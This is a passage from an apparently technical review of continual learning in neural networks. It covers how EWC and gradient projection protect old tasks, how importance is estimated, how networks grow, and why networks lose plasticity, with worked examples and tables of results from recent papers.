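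Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, protect directions instead. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the error multiplied by the layer's input, so every update lies in the space that the inputs span. If the weights move only at right angles to task A's inputs, the layer's responses to those inputs don't change. After task A, the method passes a sample of its data through the network and records the inputs to each layer. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of data, to find the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the recorded inputs' total squared size. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the method removes the protected part from each later gradient G:

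G ← G − GUUᵀ

After task B, it takes B's recorded inputs, subtracts what U already covers, and adds the main directions of the remainder to U.

This solves the original two-weight problem. Task A's protected direction is (1, 1). At the weights (1, 1), task B's gradient is (−2, 0), of which (−1, −1) lies along the protected direction. Subtracting that part leaves (−1, 1). Training moves the weights against this gradient, so w₁ rises and w₂ falls until they reach (3, −1), which solves both tasks. Task B's input then adds a second protected direction, and a model with two weights has only two independent directions, so the projected gradient for any third task is zero, however large the error.

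A real layer has many more directions, but the number of free ones still falls with each task that brings new inputs. Protecting a smaller share of the recorded inputs slows this but allows some forgetting. U already covers most of the inputs of a similar task, so the task uses up fewer directions, but the projection also removes most of its gradient. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, these methods work poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily, and newer versions relax the constraint to allow some sharing.

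A mask that freezes weights discards the new task's gradient for those weights, even if that gradient is large. Re-initialising the weights would not free them for the new task unless the mask changed too.

### How to measure importance

Poor estimates of importance waste some of the room that remains. Computing EWC's F exactly takes a separate gradient for every class of every example, so many programmers take shortcuts. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each:

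| How importance is computed | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All classes, all examples | 84.91% |
| All classes, 500 examples | 84.57% |
| One class per example, drawn from the network's predictions | 83.77% |
| The correct class only | 83.28% |
| The correct class only, combining a batch's gradients before squaring | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 69.53% |

The standard errors are about 0.7 points for the penalised networks, so the differences between the methods are modest. On a similar split of MNIST, all five came within 0.2 points of each other. The best penalty strength, λ, differed much more, and the batch method needed a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. One reason is that the batch method combines gradients before squaring them, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel, although their squares average 1. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used a different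 shortcut may therefore hold the weights much too loosely or much too tightly.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) describes a further problem, caused by confident predictions. With the correct-class shortcut, the penalty protects task A less as the network learns it better. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to a class's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The shortcut makes importance depend on the square of this difference, which for the correct class is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. The exact calculation is less affected, because with two classes it gives p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.99, or about 100 times the shortcut's value.

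This vanishing gradient arises when the program computes importance, after training on task A has finished. The gradients used there never update any weights, so the problem is different from the vanishing gradient that makes saturated sigmoid units hard to train. Training on task B uses B's own gradients, which may not vanish at all. The direct result is that the weights get too little protection and the network forgets task A. It can also reduce plasticity indirectly if the experimenter raises λ to compensate, because the weights whose importance did not vanish then become harder to change.

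Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every class score while computing importance. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake, and its gradient is large. They also argue that Memory Aware Synapses has the opposite fault. It can strongly protect the weights behind a very negative score, even though that score hardly affects the predicted probabilities. They tested these methods on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without storing any old images:

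| Method | Final accuracy, 50 classes first and then ten tasks of 5 | Final accuracy, ten tasks of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.76% | 10.60% |
| Online EWC | 16.12% | 12.78% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 13.72% | 24.36% |
| EWC-DR | 58.94% | 35.02% |

The first column favours any method that protects the first task well, because that task contains half the classes. The gain is smaller but still large when the tasks are equal in size. The EWC baseline may also be weak, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, a library that uses the batch shortcut, according to van de Ven. Reversing the scores is a heuristic, because the result no longer estimates the curvature of task A's loss. If one wrong class has a score far below the others, the reversal will give that class a high importance too.

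Better protection did not noticeably reduce plasticity in a shorter test, in which Liu and Chang trained a pretrained vision-and-language model on four tasks in turn. Just after each task, the model's accuracy on that task with EWC-DR was within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy with ordinary EWC. By the end of the sequence, the model trained with ordinary EWC had lost 91% of its gain from training on one task, judging statements about pairs of photographs, while the model trained with EWC-DR had lost only 27%.

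### Letting importance fade

Online EWC, part of the 2018 two-network method Progress and Compress, stops the importance of weights from growing without limit. Before adding the importance measured on a new task, it multiplies the old total by a number slightly below 1.

In the random-pattern model, a factor of 0.99 makes the total level off at 100/M. With 100 weights, the model then keeps correcting half of each new pattern's error, however many patterns it has seen. But old memories fade exponentially again, at a rate that depends on the factor the experimenter chooses. With 0.99, they lose half their strength over about 140 new patterns, compared with about 70 when there is no penalty.

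In all 18 of Liu and Chang's image-classification settings, online EWC, which uses fading, ended with higher accuracy than EWC. But its accuracy never reached 30%, so fading was far from solving the problem.

### Adding new units

A network can also grow. NORACL, proposed by Raghunathan and colleagues, starts with a small network and adds units to a layer when two measurements both indicate that the layer is full. The first is the share of units whose outputs are independent of one another on the current batch, which must exceed 90% of its value at the end of the previous task. The second is the share of the layer's weights whose importance to the current task exceeds a running average of past importance. In the MNIST experiments, this share had to reach about three-quarters.

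The number of new units depends on how far the first measurement exceeds its threshold. Suppose a layer has 32 units, and 80% of them were independent at the end of the last task. The threshold is then 72%. If 85% are independent now, the excess is 13 percentage points, and the layer gains 13% of 32, or about four units. Their incoming weights start small and random, and their outgoing weights start at zero, so adding the units doesn't change the network's output at first. The new weights also start with zero importance, so no penalty holds them near their initial values. The network can't grow again until it has made three more passes through the data.

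Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in the random-pattern model, the new units absorb all of a new pattern's error and the old weights do not change, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a held and a free weight. The old outputs can still change, because a new unit can also respond to old inputs, and training its outgoing weights can then alter the answers for them. In practice the damage seems to be small. In networks trained on permuted MNIST, removing the units that had grown during one task had a negligible or slightly positive effect on earlier tasks.

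Over ten permuted MNIST tasks, a network with two hidden layers grew to about 49,000 weights and reached an average accuracy of 79.4%. The largest fixed-size network tested had about 55,000 weights and reached 73.3%. Nearly all the growth was in the first layer, as one would expect when each task rearranges the pixels but keeps the same labels. When each task was to classify a different pair of digits, the network needed only about 23,000 weights. Adding a fixed number of units for every task reached only 53.8% on permuted MNIST, with about 76,000 weights, so it matters when and where the units are added.

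A harder test simulated planning for five tasks and then receiving 50. The initial network had two layers of 32 units. NORACL finished with an average accuracy of about 48% over all 50 permuted MNIST tasks, better than a fixed network of the original size and one that started with NORACL's final layer sizes of 75 and 32 units. This is still a poor result, and Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough fixed network would probably have beaten all three.

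Raghunathan and colleagues explain the growing network's advantage by counting how many weights remain free. Each weight contributes 1/(1 + λF), so one with λF = 9 counts as a tenth of a free weight. This count fell most slowly in the growing network. In a 100-task version of the test, however, the growing network was more accurate than a fixed network of similar final size, even though both ended with about the same count. They suggest that fresh weights are more useful than ones that have survived many tasks. The count is based only on the penalty, so it cannot detect units that have stopped receiving useful gradients.

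The proof adds up importance over all tasks, but the experiments use a running average in which each task's contribution shrinks by a tenth with every new task. After 50 tasks, less than 1% of the first task's original contribution remains. Some of the decline in accuracy is therefore probably ordinary forgetting of tasks that the penalty no longer protects. The method has so far been tried only on small fully connected networks, and its memory use grows with the size of the network.

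### Whether pretraining leaves more room

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested networks that received their inputs from a frozen, pretrained image model. On five tasks made from CIFAR-10, fixed-size networks with EWC scored about 85% whether they had 82,000 or 1.5 million weights. NORACL reached 86.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. With good features provided, a shortage of weights did not seem to be the main limit on performance.

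*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the pretrained model itself changes. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which learns a change to a weight matrix as the product AB of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 10, this means training 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Many continual-learning methods keep a separate pair of matrices for each task. The paper's method, EWC-LoRA, instead adds AB to the model's weights after each task and then starts a new pair, so the model does not grow.

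It matters where the penalty applies. If A and B each contain a single number, changing them from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) leaves their product the same, but separate penalties on A and B would charge for both changes. EWC-LoRA therefore penalises the product, using one importance value for each weight in the full matrix. Zheng and colleagues compared the options on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100:

| Penalty | Final average accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
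|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% |
| On the product, with fixed importance from the pretrained model | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% |
| On A and B separately | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% |
| On the product, with importance updated after each task | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% |

EWC-LoRA raised stability by almost seven points and lowered plasticity by less than one. In terms of the random-pattern example, a pretrained model has many weights and starts each new task with a smaller error, so there may be little left to correct, even if the weights are stiff. However, EWC-LoRA needs a substantial 6 GB of extra memory during training.

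Ten tasks are too few to show whether a model eventually runs out of room for new ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the importance estimates become less accurate over long sequences, and that plasticity was lower on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renderings of ImageNet classes. Their penalty also covers only the tasks in the sequence, not everything the model learned in pretraining. Of the four versions, the one that estimated importance from the pretrained model had the lowest plasticity. Zheng and colleagues attribute its poor performance to noise in the estimate, but a penalty that protected all of a model's general abilities might well leave less room for new tasks from the start.

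## How a network loses the ability to learn without any penalty

A network with no consolidation penalty can overwrite what it learned on old tasks, but it can still become worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained standard networks on hundreds or thousands of tasks in a row, with no penalty for moving the weights away from their old values. The networks learned the early tasks well and the later ones much less well. Some ended up no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

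Psychologists had noticed the problem before deep learning existed. Ellis and Lambon Ralph, whose 2000 paper is among the precedents Dohare and colleagues cite, used connectionist networks to argue that the disadvantage of late-learned words reflects a loss of plasticity in a maturing system.

### The main demonstrations

In the first demonstration, Continual ImageNet, each task was to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million pairs, and later pairs are no harder on average than earlier ones. For each task, the researchers trained a convolutional network on 1,200 small images for 250 passes, then tested it on 200 others. It classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was only slightly more accurate than a linear model at some learning rates and less accurate at others.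 Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first tasks before declining.

The second demonstration added classes from CIFAR-100 five at a time, until the network had to choose among all 100. The old images stayed available, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Because the task gets harder as classes are added, the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it lowered accuracy, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one. It was an 18-layer residual network trained with standard techniques, including batch normalisation and a falling learning rate that restarted with each new set of classes.

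The third used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experimenters usually stop such runs at about 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, since the ant lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported loss of plasticity in DQN and Rainbow, two algorithms that learn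 to estimate the value of each action.

Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on up to 800 permuted MNIST tasks, showing each image only once. Online accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. The decline was steepest in small networks, but it occurred even with 10,000 units per layer or a million examples per task.

### Dead and dormant units

A single unit can show how learning stops. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. That input is called the pre-activation. Suppose a model has one such unit and its output is v × max(0, wx + b). With half the squared error as the loss and an error of e (output minus target), the gradients are

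- for v: e × max(0, wx + b)
- for w: e × v × s × x
- for b: e × v × s

where s is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Let w = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If a new task sets the target to −9, the error and all three gradients are 10. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers each parameter by 2, which gives w = −1, b = −2 and v = −1. The pre-activation is now −3, so the output is 0 and the error is still 9. But all three gradients are zero, because the unit's output and slope are both zero. If the inputs always lie between 0 and 1, as scaled pixel values do, no input can make this unit active again.

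More training will not help here, and there is no penalty to remove, but resetting w to 1 and b to 0 does help. The output is then −1 and the gradient for w is −8, so learning resumes. In the earlier example, where a penalty held the weight, training returned the reset weight to its old resting point.

A unit that is still active on a few inputs gets a small gradient from them, so it is dormant rather than dead. A dead unit in a deeper layer can revive if the outputs of the layers below it change. But as units die, the network has fewer left to learn with. On permuted MNIST, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks at one learning rate, and most units in the network controlling the ant became dormant.

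### Shifted pre-activations

Designers usually choose a network's initial weights so that pre-activations are centred near zero with a moderate spread. Training can shift them far from this range. A ReLU dies if its pre-activations become strongly negative, while a sigmoid unit saturates at either extreme, as in the earlier example of entrenchment.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, describe a less obvious problem with ReLUs whose pre-activation is positive for every input. These "zombie units" pass the pre-activation on unchanged. Gradients still flow through them, but the units are linear, and stacking linear layers gives only another linear function. A deep network with too many of them can therefore express little more than a shallow one.

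These shifts can happen quickly. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then replaced the labels. Just after the switch, the network's predictions became much less certain and the number of dead units jumped. At the same time, there was a spike in gradients that pushed a unit's pre-activation the same way for every input. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed similar jumps in the number of linear units.

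*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity. Such networks can learn only linear functions, however. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) distinguishes a network's plasticity from the limits of its architecture by comparing the network's loss with the lowest loss that architecture could reach on the task. By that standard, a linear network can be fully plastic and still perform badly.

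### Growing weights

The average size of the weights rose steadily in the permuted MNIST networks as they lost plasticity. Large weights can slow learning because each update changes them by a smaller proportion. The effect is clearest with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by 10 leaves its output unchanged. But the gradient becomes ten times smaller while the weights are ten times larger, so an update with the same learning rate changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size.

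Raising the learning rate can counteract this. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping the effective learning rate from falling too far reduces plasticity loss, and that raising it again can restore much of the feature learning seen early in training. Without normalisation, large weights can also slow gradient descent by making the loss much more sharply curved in some directions than in others.

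### Features that duplicate one another

A layer with 1,000 active units is of little use if they all respond in the same way. Researchers measure this with the effective rank. They record the layer's outputs for many inputs in a matrix, find its singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern in the outputs, and divide these by their total to get shares pₖ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

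Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4, but four patterns with strengths 97, 1, 1 and 1 give only about 1.2.

Dohare and colleagues suggest that training tends to end in a low-rank solution to the current task, which becomes the starting point for the next. The rank falls further with each task, so the network starts each new one with fewer useful features to combine. A low rank can be harmless for the task just learned but a bad starting point for others.

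If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so plain gradient descent can never separate them. Adding random noise to one of them would break the symmetry. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that gradient descent cannot leave certain regions of weight space once it has entered them, and describes a tension between feature rank and plasticity that drives networks into these regions.

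### Flat and sharp directions

Gradient descent reduces error quickly along directions in which the loss curves strongly, and slowly along nearly flat ones. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, practically all of the error is gone along a direction with a curvature of 1, but 99% of it remains along one with a curvature of 0.001. If most of a new task's error lies along flat directions, the network cannot learn the task in the steps it is given.

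In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) proposed that the loss curves along fewer directions as a network trains. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) measured this on Continual ImageNet. The loss curved along many directions at the start of task 50, but along only a few by task 300. They also proved that, in a simplified and extremely wide network, shuffling the pixels of MNIST images does not change these curvatures, so the shuffling cannot explain why the number of curved directions falls.

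Excessive curvature causes trouble too, because one very sharp direction limits the learning rate for all the others, just as a stiff penalty does.

### Out-of-date optimiser state

A network carries over its optimiser's state from one task to the next, as well as its weights. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set each weight's step. By default, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%, so the second adapts much more slowly.

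Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.001 and jumps to 1 when the task changes. Before the switch, the ratio of the average gradient to the square root of the average squared gradient is 1. One step later, the average gradient is about 0.1 and the average squared gradient is about 0.001, so the ratio is about 3.2. After ten steps with the gradient at 1, the ratio is about 6.5. The weight then moves more than six times as far per step as normal, and steps this large can push units into the dead region. If both averages keep 99% of their previous value at each step, the ratio stays below 1 throughout these ten steps.

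On permuted MNIST, Adam with its default settings left about 60% of units dead and lost plasticity much faster than plain gradient descent. In the simulated ant experiment, setting the decay rates of both of Adam's moving averages to 0.99 made the decline less severe but did not stop it.

### Which causes matter

Most of these problems tend to appear together, and *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of them are linked. The paper measures how far a layer's weight matrix is from one that preserves the length of its inputs. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, keeping this deviation small limits sharp curvature, keeps the feature rank up and prevents dormant units. For example, if the square root of the deviation is 0.5, every unit's average activity is at least 58% of its layer's average. Because these problems tend to appear together, a correlation between one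 of them and slow learning is weak evidence that it is the cause. Experiments that change one while leaving others alone are more informative.

An earlier paper by Lyle and others, from 2023, found that no single quantity, such as the size of the weights or the number of dead units, explained every case of lost plasticity. The permuted MNIST experiments of Dohare and colleagues support this. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero rather than towards an anchor, stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, although units kept dying and the rank kept falling. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds random noise to the weights, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, even though the effective rank was lower than in the untreated network. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without much changing the weight size, the number of dead units or the effective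 rank. A network could therefore keep learning at low rank, and dropout impaired learning through something these three quantities did not capture.

Lyle and colleagues (2024) concluded that networks lose plasticity through several independent mechanisms, so blocking one can leave the others in place. One that had received little attention involves the size of the targets. They trained networks to output random numbers for MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even though the first task had never changed. The network had apparently encoded the constant in a single direction that was much larger than its other features. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the values to be predicted often grow as the program improves. When the researchers treated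 several mechanisms at once, networks lost very little plasticity in a range of artificial tests.

Prakash and colleagues argue instead that many of these problems are aspects of the collapse in curvature. They combined L2 regularisation with a term that rewards high feature rank. The network kept its curved directions and its plasticity while both were in place, and lost them when both were removed. The collapse also came before the failure to learn. This is good evidence that curvature matters, but the combination also changes weight size and rank, so it can't show that curvature alone is responsible. They acknowledge that their causal claim rests on experiments rather than proof. Rewarding rank alone failed in all four of their test settings, and L2 alone failed on Continual ImageNet. Dohare and colleagues, however, found that L2 kept improving performance on Continual ImageNet for at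 least 5,000 tasks, so its success probably depends on details of the network and its tuning.

Some networks fail in a way that the training loss doesn't reveal. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, track how strongly a network shrinks or stretches small differences between inputs. Learning to classify squeezes examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and both effects build up over many tasks. If a new task's inputs fall in a squeezed region, the network can hardly tell them apart, and both training and test accuracy drop. If they fall in an overstretched region, tiny differences have large effects, and the network can still fit its training examples but does worse on new ones. According to Wang, Dai and colleagues, squeezing is more likely to cause the failure when the layer that represents the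 inputs has few dimensions, and overstretching when it has many. They found both types of failure in real datasets, sometimes in the same network. Blending examples from different classes during training reduced the overstretching, while blending examples of the same class under different labels reduced the squeezing.

### Predicting whether a network can still learn

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have a high feature rank and still be unable to learn. An experimenter therefore can't rely on a high rank to judge a network's plasticity without training it further. Their counterexample works for any number of inputs from four upwards. With 100 inputs, the output weights all start at zero. Each of the first 98 inputs activates its own hidden unit and the last two activate none, so the rank is 98 out of a possible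 100. The targets are 0 for the first 98 inputs, and 1 and −1 for the last two. The first 98 outputs are already correct, so they produce no gradient. The last two are wrong, but they produce no gradient either because no hidden units are active. The network never learns, while a wide enough network with random hidden weights would very probably remove almost all of the error in one step.

Whether a network can learn therefore depends on the task as well as on the network. The measure they propose, optimisation readiness, uses the new task's labels. It is the product of two quantities:

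- gradient strength: |g|² / loss
- gradient reliability: |g|² / (|g|² + noise)

Here g is the gradient over all the new task's data, and the noise is the average squared distance between g and the gradient from a small batch. If |g|² is 4, the loss is 2, and the noise is 4, then strength is 2, reliability is 0.5, and readiness is 1.

They saved networks at many points during long training runs and trained each one a little further on a held-out task. They then measured how often each indicator correctly predicted which of two networks would reduce its loss by the larger proportion over 100 steps. Random guessing would be right half the time.

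| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of features | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the curvature matrix | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

On permuted MNIST, the share of active units did worse than guessing, so counting dead units can be misleading. The rank of the features did nearly as well as readiness there, but not on the regression problem. In another test, on images of clothing, the squared size of the gradient alone was right 96.5% of the time, against 97.1% for readiness, so most of the benefit seems to come simply from using the new task's gradient.

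### Whether abrupt task switches exaggerate the problem

Most of these experiments switch abruptly from one task to another. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, object that real change is usually gradual. The word "sick", for example, acquired the sense of "cool" while keeping its older meaning. Liu and Mou tested gradual transitions between tasks. For random image labels, they gradually shifted each old label to complete uncertainty and then to the new label. For shuffled pixels, they averaged the old and new images. In a more general version, they mixed examples of both tasks and gradually raised the share of new ones.

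With abrupt changes of random MNIST labels, an untreated network fell from 100% training accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. Making each change in two stages helped somewhat, and with 50 stages accuracy stayed close to perfect, apart from a minor loss after task 35. Blending also worked for a small language model that learned a series of artificial ciphers. Lyle and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline, even though the total number of replacements was the same.

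Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a moving solution if each change is small enough. The proof assumes that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated version of the last, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. The second assumption excludes the flat directions that Prakash and colleagues blame for the failure, so the theorem does not show that gradual change would prevent those directions from appearing. Fading labels into complete uncertainty may also help independently of gradual change, by undoing the network's overconfident predictions before the new labels arrive.

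There is evidence that networks can also lose plasticity when their data change slowly. In a regression problem that Dohare and colleagues designed, the rule linking inputs to outputs never changed, and only one of the slowly varying input bits flipped at a time. Performance still got worse over 3 million examples with all six types of unit they tried, and ReLU networks fell to the level of a linear model. These networks had only five hidden units, so the result may not apply to larger ones. The ant that collapsed on a floor of constant friction had a larger network and faced no change of task, although its changing behaviour did alter the data it learned from. Abrupt switches are not the only cause of plasticity loss, but they clearly make it worse, and the benchmarks probably overstate how quickly it would appear in a slowly changing setting. Some real changes are abrupt too, such as moving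 a robot to a new building.

### Telling the two failures apart

If a network trained with a consolidation penalty now learns poorly, the penalty may be keeping its weights from changing, some of its units may have stopped learning, or both. The most direct test is to remove the penalty and check whether the network learns the new task as well as a freshly initialised one. Lyle and colleagues use the same standard when they define loss of plasticity as being unable to optimise as effectively as a randomly initialised network.

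The experimenter trains three networks of the same design on the new task, with the same data and number of steps. One starts from the old weights and keeps the penalty, another starts from the old weights without it, and the last starts from fresh random weights, also without it. Three invented sets of accuracies show how to read the results:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
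| Fresh weights, no penalty | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Old weights, no penalty | 89% | 62% | 75% |
| Old weights, with penalty | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Points lost to the state of the weights | 1 | 28 | 15 |
| Points lost to the penalty | 29 | 2 | 15 |

All three networks score 60% with the penalty, but they need different fixes. Network 1 can learn almost perfectly well once the penalty is removed, and re-initialising its weights would achieve little if the penalty and its anchors stayed in place. Network 2 would improve a lot if its weights were re-initialised, but only a little if the penalty were weakened. Network 3 needs both a weaker penalty and re-initialised weights.

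Comparing the network with fresh weights can reveal a lost ability to learn that importance values hide. If a unit is dead on all of task A's inputs, its weights have gradients of zero, so elastic weight consolidation gives them an importance of zero and leaves them free to move. But if the unit is also dead on task B's inputs, those weights will not move, with or without the penalty.

Each network should have its own tuned learning rate, because a strong penalty limits which rates can be used. The optimiser's state should be reset in all three networks, and a further run that keeps the old state will show whether that state was part of the problem. Recording the whole learning curve also helps, because a network that is only slow will catch up with more training.

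Old weights can also do worse than fresh ones because their features are misleading for the new task. To check, the experimenter can repeat the last two runs with random labels on the new task's images. No feature learned earlier is systematically wrong for random labels, so a network that memorises the labels more slowly than a fresh one has probably become harder to train. If it memorises them just as quickly but still does worse on the real task's test images, the more likely explanations are misleading features or the overstretching that Wang, Dai and colleagues describe.

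## Re-initialising the whole network, fully or in part

If a network learns a new task worse than a freshly initialised one would, the simplest fix is to re-initialise all its weights. This restores plasticity but erases everything the old weights stored. In most of the experiments below, the network could still relearn from the old data, and no consolidation penalty limited changes to its weights.

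### Warm starts

Suppose a hospital trains a network on its X-ray images and later collects more. It can train a new network on the whole collection or continue from the existing weights, which is called a warm start. In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that a warm start often gives a worse network, even though the network has already learned something about the images. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes their set-up, in which data arrived in chunks and the network trained each time on all the chunks so far. Warm-started networks reached final training losses similar to those of networks retrained from scratch, so they could still fit their data, but they did significantly worse on unseen data.

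The gap can appear without a change of task, even when the first chunk is a random sample of the full dataset. A small random sample still has accidental patterns. If most of the ships in the first chunk have grey skies behind them, the network may learn to rely on the sky, and it may keep doing so after more varied images arrive. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* adds that random initial weights are designed to be relatively easy to overwrite, whereas learned features may be much harder.

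Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that after a warm start, modern networks can generally still lower the training loss but generalise less well. Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, removed most of this gap in generalisation. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* found no gap under standard training schemes that include augmentation, whether the networks started from scratch or from a pretrained model. Both results suggest that experiments without augmentation exaggerate the problem, so it makes sense to measure the gap under normal training conditions before trying to fix it.

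### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a partial reset called shrink and perturb. It multiplies every weight by a factor below one and adds a little random noise. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, the noise comes from a freshly initialised network:

new weight = 0.4 × old weight + 0.1 × fresh random weight

A weight of 0.5 whose fresh counterpart is −0.2 therefore becomes 0.18. That work used the same two factors for every architecture and dataset. They are close to the best values in Ash and Adams's own set-up, where shrink and perturb did better than retraining from scratch.

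Shrinking the weights can help because it increases the gradients from old examples that had almost stopped influencing them, so those examples shape the weights again alongside the new ones. In a three-layer ReLU network with no constant terms, multiplying every weight by 0.4 multiplies the outputs by 0.4³, or 0.064. If the scores for two classes were 10 and 0, they become 0.64 and 0. The network still predicts the same class, but its confidence falls from 99.995% to about 65%. If that class is correct, the size of the gradient with respect to its score rises from about 0.00005 to 0.35. The noise separates units that have become duplicates of one another.

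In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, shrink and perturb improved generalisation on every dataset tested. Adding data augmentation and L2 regularisation brought the warm-started network's generalisation even closer to that of a freshly initialised one.

Shrink and perturb treats useful and harmful weights alike. DASH, a 2024 method described by Han and colleagues, shrinks weights by different amounts, depending on how their direction compares with that of the loss gradient. It makes this comparison using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. DASH aims to suppress memorised noise while keeping features useful for the task.

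### Periodic resets in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so early experience gets replayed more often than later experience. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and, after each one, replays a single stored step chosen at random. By the end, it has replayed step 1,000 about seven times on average, and step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

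In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent can overfit its early experience, with lasting damage to later learning. They call this tendency the primacy bias. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. In one version, the agent collected 100 data points and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. It had still not recovered after almost a million further data points.

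An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, so the failure could have come from the data rather than the network. One experiment tested this by taking the stored experience of an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and giving it to a freshly initialised agent. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were good enough and the old network had been unable to learn from them.

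Their remedy was to re-initialise some or all of the layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it with SAC and two other algorithms, SPR and DrQ, and adapted the resets to each:

| Algorithm and test | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated bodies, direct measurements | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
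| DrQ, simulated bodies, camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets are 26%, 31% and 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC with and without resets overlap. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results and is the best over several training settings. The Atari scores use a different scale from the other two.

Resets helped most when agents trained heavily on each piece of experience. With four updates per step, resets improved SPR by over 40%, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. On a running task that SAC already handled well, resets caused only brief dips in performance. In one task with rare rewards, a DrQ agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from those successes, while an agent with resets learned to perform almost perfectly.

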